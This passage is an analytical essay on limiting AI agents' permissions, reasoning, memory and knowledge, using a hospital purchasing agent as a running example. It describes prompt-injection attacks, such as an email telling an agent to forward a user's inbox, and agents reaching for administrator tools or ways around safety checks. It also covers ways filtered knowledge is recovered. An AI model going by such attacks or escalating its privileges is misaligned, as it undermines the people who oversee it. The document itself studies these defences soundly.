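The purchasing agent can't grant permissions to anyone, but the IT staff can raise its limit whenever they like, so the literal answer to "could the agent ever get a higher limit?" is yes. Harrison and colleagues noticed the same problem and advised removing trusted users from the table before asking, since otherwise nearly every system would count as unsafe. That is sensible, but the guarantee is then no longer purely mathematical, because it assumes that the IT staff will stay trustworthy whatever the agent writes to them.

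An operator can test each change to the list as it comes up instead of relying on prediction. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission check for AI agents that works this way. A language model drafts a list of permitted tool calls for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate program, a logic solver, then checks whether the revised list would allow any call that the old one refused. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. Even an attacker who completely fools the language model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without approval.

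### A proof and an email

Whether some outputs are safe to accept doesn't depend on how intelligent their author is. A formal proof is the clearest example. Even when a proof is very hard to find, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules.

Schneider describes a security technique that relies on this, called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's policy, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the program obeys the policy even if the supplier is hostile and far cleverer than the user.

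Suppose the hospital asks a very powerful AI to prove that the software in its infusion pumps never exceeds the set dose. The AI may only submit a proof, the checker returns "accept" or "reject", and nobody reads the proof. The attainable maximum is then tiny, since any policy can at most choose between two answers, and it can't obtain an "accept" for a false statement. The checker may still have a bug, and the statement may not express what the hospital meant, for instance if it leaves out what happens when the battery runs low.

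The agent's email to a supplier has no such checker. The quality of the argument affects the supplier directly, and only the supplier is available to judge it. An engineer who read the AI's proof to learn from it would be in the same position, because the checker verifies only that the proof is valid, not how else the text might affect a reader.

Many useful outputs fall between the two. If the agent draws up a delivery timetable, a short program can confirm that every ward gets its gloves and that the total cost stays within budget. But thousands of timetables may pass the hospital's tests, and the agent could choose one that gives most of the business to a single supplier.

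### Proving that the check works

A permission check is a program, and a more capable agent will be better at finding bugs in it. Engineers can sometimes rule out bugs by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that controls access with object capabilities. In 2009 its developers finished a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces the access restrictions an operator sets up. These proofs cover every program that could run on the kernel, including any written by a more capable agent.

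The original 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the translation from C into machine instructions were correct. Later work removed the assumption about translation for some processors. The proofs still don't cover leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory the operating system was supposed to protect. A proof that assumes the processor works as documented can't rule out such a flaw. The proofs also take a lot of work. The 2009 proof ran to some 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code, and the software around a modern agent is much larger and changes far more often.

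One way to reduce the work of verification is to verify only a small component that everything else has to go through. Parkinson and colleagues propose making this component an issuer that lends the agent extra access for short periods and deducts units from a budget, based on how powerful the access is and how long the agent holds it. Over any period, the total access lent can't exceed the budget at the start plus whatever has refilled since, unless the owner approves more. In their illustrative settings, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, so an agent could use at most 900 units in an hour. The deductions increase as a session nears the forbidden combination, and in their example reading one private code repository uses at least 3 units a minute. The agent could therefore hold read access to at most five repositories for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues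 claim this limit holds "whatever the model does".

They have not built the system, and the claim depends on four assumptions. The agent's everyday access must be safe, the labels for sensitive data and outside channels must be correct, and access must end soon after the issuer withdraws it. Every route by which the agent can act must also pass through the issuer, which they consider the most demanding assumption. If a tool keeps an old password that nobody recorded, for example, the agent can cause effects that the issuer never counted. They also point out that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret within seconds of reading it.

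If the check itself relies on a language model, guarantees become much weaker and the agent's capability matters again. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider a check that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an agent that made 100 such requests would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An intelligent attacker would do better by searching for requests that the model misjudges.

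Even a perfectly reliable check can enforce only rules written in terms of the requests it receives. Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish buying an item from closing a window. One project they review instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the difference is visible.

### How close today's agents come to least privilege

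Most operators grant far more permissions than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a security vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They also describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

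An agent with too many permissions might still choose to use only the narrow ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 language models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones, such as administrator access. All six could do the task, but the narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a dropped connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one to try.

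Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 went straight for a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in another 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 more after two failed. The agents also sought administrator access, or ways around a safety check, more readily than they extended a task to more users or systems.

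Encouragingly, some of the stronger models did best, though Yang and colleagues think this may be due to training as well as capability. The scenarios were artificial, and a real agent might have better grounds to suspect that a failing tool was the wrong one. In any case, a habit of restraint doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid the broad tools. The agents had permission to use all six tools, so a permission check would have allowed every choice they made. If the operator had left the broad tools off the list, the agents couldn't have used them, whatever their habits.

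Progent is designed to write those shorter lists automatically. Shi and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. One example is an email that tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Without Progent | With Progent |
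|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. Most of the drop in successful attacks came from the initial list, which cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later revisions.

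These figures don't measure Progent's formal guarantee. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the rule that permissions can't grow without approval barely constrained the agent. The results mainly show that a language model can write a good list of permissions. When a person reviewed the initial list and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions asked for wider permissions, which should make careful review practical. But people don't always review carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

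The tested models are also well behind current ones, and the attacks came from fixed benchmarks. During 2026, agents at more than one leading AI company got past limits their developers had intended to hold. An operator therefore can't use results like Progent's to estimate how often a stronger agent would find a way around the check, although the check would still refuse any listed tool call that broke its rules.

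Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission. For example, a glove supplier could write its catalogue entry so that the purchasing agent prefers its product to equally good ones. The agent would still be ordering from an approved supplier for less than 500 dollars, which the list allows.

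## Can thinking and learning themselves be put under permission?

A hospital's purchasing agent that is misled by a flattering catalogue entry breaks no rule when it orders the gloves. But it needs processor time to read the entry and storage to remember the supplier next month, and the hospital controls both. Advocates of least privilege can therefore reply that an operator can withhold the resources needed for reasoning and learning, just as it can withhold tools.

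Operating systems have rationed resources in this way for decades. In KeyKOS, a 1980s mainframe system built on object capabilities, a program needed permission to use the processor. It held a reference to a meter, an object containing a supply of processor time, and it stopped running when the meter reached zero. A meter stops a program equally reliably however capable the program is, because it only has to count processor time. A program could set up a smaller meter for a helper program, but the time the helper used also counted against the larger meter. Similar objects, called space banks, rationed storage.

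### Budgets for reasoning

Tokens are the natural thing to count for a language model. If the hospital allows its purchasing agent 20,000 tokens per order, the agent can't carry out long searches, such as working through hundreds of ways to get round the ordering system's limits. That allowance would also be far too small for the hacking tasks that AISI's agents solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

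Short thoughts can matter just as much, though. An agent that already knows what phenylalanine-free formula is for can infer a baby's diagnosis in one sentence, and the manager who worked out the new pharmacist's salary needed a single subtraction. A token budget limits how long the agent can think, but it doesn't determine which conclusion the agent reaches or how much damage that conclusion could do.

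Agents can also do more each year with a fixed token budget. In AISI's hacking tests, newer models completed much longer tasks than older ones on the same number of tokens. To hold the agent's capability steady, the hospital would have to cut the budget every time it changed the model, and nobody knows how to work out how large each cut should be.

The hospital also has to decide what each budget covers. If every order has its own token allowance and the agent keeps notes between orders, it can spread one problem over 50 orders and use a million tokens on it. If every agent has its own allowance, an agent that can start nine helpers has ten times as many tokens to use. Nested meters like those in KeyKOS can limit the agent and its helpers together, but the notes need a separate control.

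### Memory, code, helpers and weights

Denying an agent permission to write files stops it from saving notes, but the harness can still save the conversation. Actions the agent is allowed to take can also serve as memory. For example, email replies usually quote earlier messages, so what the agent writes to a supplier may come back to it weeks later.

Without permission to run code, the agent can't simulate a thousand flu seasons or reuse a script that worked. It can still follow the steps of a short program in its reasoning, but this is slow, leads to more mistakes, and uses up its token budget.

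A tool that an agent makes for itself is often a script with a name and a description, so a ban on running code also covers most such tools. If an operator does allow them, they can change what reaches the permission check. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards bundling a sequence of tool calls behind a single command. Developers do this because long lists of tools crowd the context window (one browser-automation package adds 32 tools). If the check receives only the single command, approving it approves every step in the bundle. An operator who lets an agent write its own bundles should therefore check each step as it runs.

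An agent has more room to think when it can start a subagent, a second agent that takes on part of the job. The subagent works in its own context window and returns only its result, so the first agent can handle problems that would overflow a single window. Without subagents, an agent can still work through the parts one after another, but more slowly and with a more crowded context.

Permission to change the weights is the easiest to withhold. The purchasing agent cannot access its own weights, and the model's supplier can check that they haven't changed since yesterday by comparing two files. Freezing the weights prevents one kind of lasting change, but the model keeps everything it learned in training and can still learn within its context, as GPT-6 Astra did in the puzzle games.

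### Where SemaClaw draws the line

Developers of agent software already have to decide whether to use these controls. SemaClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents from the Chinese appliance company Midea, divides an agent's tools into two groups. Tools that reach outside the agent, such as file operations, outbound requests and anything the user has installed, need the user's consent for each act by default, which the user gives or refuses with buttons in a chat message. Built-in tools, including memory search and the tool that hands tasks to other agents, need no consent. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tools operate "entirely within the agent's own scope" and can't affect other systems, and that asking for approval at every call would make the agent unusable.

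This policy is sensible if the only concern is what the agent does to other systems. It also covers subagents, because one piece of approval software handles every agent's requests. But it leaves the agent's internal growth almost unrestricted. SemaClaw automatically writes daily logs and keeps them for 50 days, and the agent can search them at any time. Zhu and colleagues say that tools extend what an agent can do in the world, while subagents extend what it can "think".

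The hospital could instead require a permission check for memory searches, which are external acts by Surapani and colleagues' definition. That choice affects capability. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes agent software, in which changing only the harness raised a model's success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%.

The boundary is also not clear-cut, because SemaClaw's built-in tool for delivering outbound messages needs no consent either. These messages presumably go to the user's own chat, but a persuasive one could still have effects well outside the agent's scope.

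### Drexler's scheme for rationing knowledge

In 2015, Drexler proposed a much more thorough form of control, which has five steps. He designed it for a situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work internally, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them before anyone has solved the problem of control.

1. Engineers ask such an AI to build the smallest system that can still pass a wide range of tests after suitable teaching. "Smallest" means that the system has the shortest description, which is the "minimum description length" in the paper's title. Facts and vocabulary take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest learner should leave them out.
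2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner one specialty each, from a curriculum that people have audited. Drexler calls this knowledge metering.
3. They can shrink each specialist again, which removes whatever its specialty doesn't require. This may include the ability to learn.
4. They start every task from the same saved copy, or checkpoint, so that nothing the system picks up in one task carries over to the next.
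5. They combine specialists to do larger jobs. In Drexler's engineering example, one specialist talks to the user, others generate designs, and others test them in simulation.

The scheme is appealing because nobody has to work out what the system is thinking. A detailed plan for acting in the outside world needs many facts about that world, so the shrinking step should remove the plan even if no engineer could have found it. As evidence that the ability to learn can be separated from knowledge, Drexler points out that infants learn whichever language they hear without knowing any words in advance.

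It is unclear how far the ability to learn can be separated from knowledge in language models. Drexler points out that machine learning already separates them, because a short program can learn from gigabytes of data. That is still true of the training program, but today's models get much of their ability to learn within a context from the same enormous amount of text that gives them their knowledge. Nobody has shown that engineers could keep that ability without most of the text.

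The scheme also assumes that the AI doing the shrinking isn't working against its makers. Drexler expects AI to become able to improve AI before it develops dangerous independent agency. If it doesn't, he expects that engineers could at least return to an early, harmless version and redevelop the ability from there. He thinks that even a hidden plan would probably disappear when the AI rebuilds the system from fresh parts. But if the AI had a reason to preserve the plan, the engineers would be relying on that same AI to remove it.

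Drexler acknowledges two other limits. The audit covers only what engineers teach the system, not what it infers from that, which he admits can be very hard to judge. He also says his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because a combination of harmless specialists could have capabilities that none of them has separately.

Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't always prevent learning from accumulating, either. Drexler's engineering system keeps a catalogue of good designs for later tasks to consult, which he describes as a narrow form of cumulative learning. The purchasing agent could start every morning from the same checkpoint and still learn about last August's late deliveries from a supplier's emails.

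A recent design for AI agents uses a similar restart. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose that a long-lived agent, which holds the user's personal details, should never deal with outsiders. For each task it starts a temporary agent, gives it only the details that the task requires, and discards it afterwards. If a malicious website tricks the temporary agent, the trick's influence ends when that agent is discarded. Learning still happens in a more protected place, because the long-lived agent keeps a memory and the software that decides which details to release learns from the outcomes of earlier tasks.

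### Forbidding a subject

An operator might instead let an AI learn freely except about certain subjects. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task-directed AGI that is forbidden to model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such an AI could become superb at physics and engineering while understanding people only crudely.

Several dangers seem to depend on a detailed understanding of minds. An AI could manipulate its programmers if it understood them well, and could improve itself more easily if it understood AI systems well. It might also simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious and could suffer, which Arbital calls mindcrime. An AI without this understanding could still do some very important jobs, because many of them mainly involve materials and machines.

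To enforce the restriction, the AI's makers would need to detect reliably when it was modelling a person or anything that people partly affect, which includes nearly everything a hospital buys. In a simpler design, human monitors would approve each new subject before the AI could think about it, and would refuse to let it think about manipulating programmers. Arbital notes that this would take constant vigilance, especially if the AI asked to model people in some new area once every second.

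A critic commenting on the entry doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The critic also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only as long as it didn't think about them, and suspects that such a flaw would cause other trouble. The second objection is stronger. A restriction on thought that has to hold perfectly is a poor substitute for an AI that would be safe without it, though it might be useful as an extra precaution.

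Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how anyone could keep an AI from modelling some part of reality. He imagines an AI that is very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Those contents affect other things, such as your electricity bill and what you carry down the stairs. To predict these accurately, the AI would probably build something that functioned as a model of your basement without officially being one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

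The same difficulty would arise with the purchasing agent. Suppose the hospital forbids it to model the mind of a supplier's sales manager. The agent could still record in a table that emails sent late in the month, with a rival's price in the first line, get bigger discounts. With enough entries, the table would effectively be a model of the sales manager.

Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect, because some level of ignorance will be good enough for its purpose. At the time, nobody had worked out how to build an exclusion that an AI would preserve as it changed itself. Researchers have since tried a more modest approach with language models, removing a subject from the text they learn from.

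### Keeping knowledge out of language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The other filter used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

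O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original exam was a poor measure because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

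The ignorance also held up fairly well under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. The extra training took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required would not stop a determined attacker. Suitable text is harder to get, as the exam and its accompanying documents cost over 200,000 dollars to produce.

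But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was given to them. They did well on 1,000 further questions that O'Brien and colleagues wrote, each presented with a research abstract containing the answer. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it prevented models from using the abstracts. Every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

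Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this weakness in *UnUnlearning*. They argue that even a model identical to one that never saw the forbidden material can regain the knowledge through its context. Suppose developers remove the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what cats are, and it knows "big" and "striped" because it needs them to understand zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in one line, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect that filtering to be imperfect too.

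The hospital would soon run into this problem. A purchasing model that had never read any medicine would not connect phenylalanine-free formula with phenylketonuria, but the formula's catalogue entry very likely names the disorder, and the agent has permission to read catalogues. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that models can acquire missing capabilities through external tools such as online search.

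Filtering has improved since O'Brien and colleagues' work. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, partly because GPT-2 had picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth as much computing. With whole-document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about a thirtieth as much.

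The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in the subjects they wanted to keep, including biology. Filtering also had a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by combining ordinary training on filtered text with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text, both during the model's main training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore a billion-parameter model's medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

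All these experiments remove subjects from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering will help least with planning, persuasion and learning from experience, which are the abilities that make internal growth most worrying. These abilities aren't confined to any set of documents that a developer could delete.

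Filtering does have one use that fits the permission approach well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave a sensitive subject out of its model, store the information in a database, and let only trusted users' agents read it. An agent would then have to make a tool call to get the information, and a permission check can refuse that call, whereas no check can block access to knowledge in the model's weights. An agent could still combine what it read with everything else it knew.

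### What the restrictions cost

The measured losses range from almost nothing to more than a third of the score.

| Restriction | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh agent with minimal data for each task (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of office tasks completed | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| A fixed set of tools, chosen before each task (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of office tasks completed | 83.8% | 71.2% |
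| Only written notes carried forward (ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort) | Score on puzzle games | 98.6% | 62.7% |
| Medical text removed from training (Rathi and Radford) | Exam questions in other subjects | Baseline | No noticeable change |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an old model, on 97 separate tasks, so a gap of 1.8 points could easily be chance. More importantly, their tasks didn't build on each other, so an agent would lose little by forgetting everything between them. ARC Prize's games reward players for building on what they have learned, and the loss there was large, though differences between the two harnesses other than memory may explain part of it.

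Restricting memory therefore seems to do little harm mainly in jobs where the agent would have learned little anyway. Buying gloves is probably in the middle, because the agent can place an ordinary order without remembering the last one but will never get better at predicting demand in August. A smaller token budget also reduces performance, as AISI's results on software tasks showed.

Filtering appears to cause almost no loss of capability in the table because the tests covered subjects that the developers wanted to keep. A hospital purchasing agent would do its job worse without medical knowledge. It might, for example, substitute cheap latex gloves for nitrile ones on a ward with patients allergic to latex.

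### Is this a ban on self-improvement?

An operator who limits an agent's reasoning, memory, helpers and weights has forbidden much of what people mean by self-improvement. The original objection to such a ban was that nobody could define self-improvement precisely enough, as Arbital's example of people building calculators showed. Some of the controls avoid this objection because nobody has to decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Software can count 20,000 tokens, compare today's weights with yesterday's, limit the number of running copies and restart the agent from a saved file.

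Memory is harder to define. SemaClaw includes a personal wiki that the user and the agent both edit, and each sees the other's changes immediately, so the same page can be both the user's document and the agent's memory. Any record that an agent can change and later read can serve as a memory, including an email thread. A complete ban on such records would rule out most useful work, and a partial ban would have to allow some records and forbid others that look similar.

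Bans on subjects are even worse, because somebody has to recognise a forbidden idea in whatever form it takes. A monitor looking for a model of the sales manager's mind might see only a table of emails and discounts.

Requiring permission for thinking and learning therefore partly bans self-improvement. The ban is precise only for things the operator can count, and it becomes vague when the operator has to interpret what the agent is doing. The precise limits mostly slow improvement after the hospital installs the agent, and a strong model may not need to improve. Even if the hospital freezes the weights, clears the context every night and allows 20,000 tokens per order, the agent will start each morning with what it learned in training, which included more writing about negotiation than any of the hospital's suppliers has read.

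## Is it enough to limit an AI's power and leave its understanding unlimited?

An operator who can do little about what an agent learned in training might prefer to control only what the agent can affect, not what it understands. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this policy for AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

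Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as AI systems become more capable, they may gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and that with enough power they may escape human control. They expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, so they concentrate on stopping it from turning into power. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could do this with a sufficiently capable system, and therefore try to ensure that a powerful system wouldn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on the system's good behaviour.

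### Withholding power

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several methods, including least privilege, audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. The hospital might keep its purchasing agent's four permissions, add an alarm for unusual spending, and choose suppliers that accept cancellations. It wouldn't ask a manager to approve every box of gloves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of control to fail because the manager stops reading the requests or a less careful competitor wins the business.

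The essay argues that companies will adopt sensible controls mainly out of self-interest, with regulators filling the gaps. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which it describes as cautious, leads the industry in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. But these are only a few companies, and a car crash is much easier to notice than a bad supply contract. The essay also concedes that social media turned out differently.

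Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why organisations are slow to trust complex models with serious decisions. The example supports them less well than they suggest. The tool, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals were already using the tool when these faults became clear, so caution had not kept it out.

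Limiting a system's power is also difficult if it can persuade people to give it more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI themselves. They add that control becomes much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. They offer two predictions to make their view of human ability testable.

### Forecasting and persuasion

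"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that chance limits how well anyone can do either task, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. In chess, by contrast, a computer's speed lets it play far better than any human.

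The early results supported them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025 in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the humans won all four, by 8.9 to 20 points on a scale where zero is a tie. Only the smallest lead could easily have been chance. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes Metaculus's comparisons of AI with humans as mostly geopolitical, so these contests come close to the terms of the prediction.

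AI has since caught up on some other tests. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, the best system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

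On September 5th, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that one developer built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

| Comparison | Result | Were the questions geopolitical? | Did the AI face a trained human team? |
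|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus quarterly contests, 2024–25 | Humans won all four | Mostly | Yes |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Probably level | Some were; half came from data series such as share prices | No, superforecasters who had worked largely alone in 2024 |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | AIs came first, second and fifth | Mixed, including oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak | No, individual entrants |

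Neither of the 2026 results therefore meets the prediction's terms. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions, and the institute compares them using a statistical estimate that it says grows less reliable over time. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has run a direct contest between AI and superforecasters on hard subjects such as geopolitics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may be largely copying the crowd. Good Judgment, where Hatch works, sells forecasts made by people, but these objections are fair. Even a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*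 (2026).

The evidence is weaker for the reason behind the prediction. If skilled people were already near the limit, AI systems should level off at about human performance. The Astral Codex Ten post puts the chance that they will go far beyond it at about 70%. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100, the post gives professional forecasters about 35 and the best team between 40 and 50. Its three rough comparisons with past advances in forecasting and computer chess suggest a ceiling for AI of 56, 65 or 85.

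Even at those ceilings, the gain on a single question would be modest. Suppose strong forecasters give an event a 50% chance and it then happens. The post estimates that the best possible AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the ceiling. An agent that makes thousands of purchases could still profit from an advantage of that size.

An agent can also do more harm without forecasting any better than people, because its forecasts are cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, the Hindustan Times reports, while one AI company quotes ten minutes and a few dollars. No hospital would pay experts to predict a shortage of one test reagent. A purchasing agent with cheap forecasts could check every item in the catalogue each morning, then buy up the reagent that the clinic across town needs. This could happen even if Narayanan and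 Kapoor's prediction is correct.

However, the contests leave out much of what an agent needs for planning. An agent has to know what will happen if it acts, such as whether a supplier will lower a price in response to an email. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for it believed AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

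The persuasion prediction is harder to check. AI out-persuaded skilled humans in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the participants risked at most a one-pound bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected on these grounds to an earlier study, which asked people to give up a 20-pound bonus to charity. Many people do that willingly, so the study revealed little about whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. A proper test would involve persuading people to do themselves real harm, which an ethics committee is unlikely to approve. For the purchasing agent, persuasion would matter even at lower stakes, because a sales manager who gives too large a discount is already acting against the supplier's interests.

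In their later writing, Narayanan and Kapoor have put more weight on the slow spread of technology than on the limits of prediction. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that a rise in capability will take decades to have its effects because there are so many bottlenecks in between. The list of essays in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* runs to August 2026, before the Metaculus Cup ended.

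If bottlenecks are the main limit on an AI's power, a better forecasting bot does little to weaken their position. But many of these bottlenecks are delays while organisations decide whether to trust a system and how to use it. These delays protect a hospital that hasn't yet given an agent permission to place orders, but protect it much less once it has.

### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

A system that could manipulate people might still have no tendency to do so. In 2015, Drexler proposed rationing what an AI learns, but this possibility later made him more relaxed about how much an AI knows. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that a system can know an enormous amount about the world and still do one narrow job safely.

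His example is machine translation. Google trained its translation systems on tens of millions of sentence pairs, covering no particular subject. One system handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters. Researchers who looked inside such systems found that the internal patterns were similar for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language, and clearly separate for sentences with different meanings. The systems had apparently learned something about meaning as well as vocabulary.

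Drexler expects that an AI translator would improve if it knew more history, molecular biology or mathematics, just as a chemistry textbook is easier to translate for someone who understands chemistry. But the extra knowledge would not make the system do anything except translate. The training data, the measure of success and the limits on computing define the task implicitly, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation to keep the system to it.

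Drexler's argument assumes that developers trained the system for its task. Most of today's agents are instead built on a general model, which developers train on a wide range of text and then train to follow many kinds of instructions. An operator narrows the model to one job with a prompt and an allowlist. The hospital's purchasing agent could also draft a lease or plan a political campaign if somebody asked. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model trained only to manage stock than for a general model instructed to do so.

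He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for jobs from driving cars to designing a city's transport, but warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint. Buying gloves can resemble either kind of task. Reordering a fixed product when stock runs low is much like translation, but an instruction to get the lowest price rewards the agent for understanding its suppliers' weaknesses.

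### Dangerous searches

Yudkowsky also starts from the narrowness of tasks, but concludes that the system should have less cognitive power. In *Limited AGI*, he reasons that an AI with a limited task may need only limited powers of thought, so its designers can leave out the dangerous ones. His advice is "don't run the search", rather than to make sure the search returns the right answer.

Suppose the hospital wants cheaper gloves. One agent considers every way to lower the price, including deceiving suppliers, and a filter then removes the unacceptable plans. Another agent only compares catalogue prices. The filter has to recognise every bad plan the first agent invents, and a more capable agent will invent more of them, whereas the second agent produces none. A permission check is also a kind of filter, so this is a good reason to limit understanding even when action permissions are tight.

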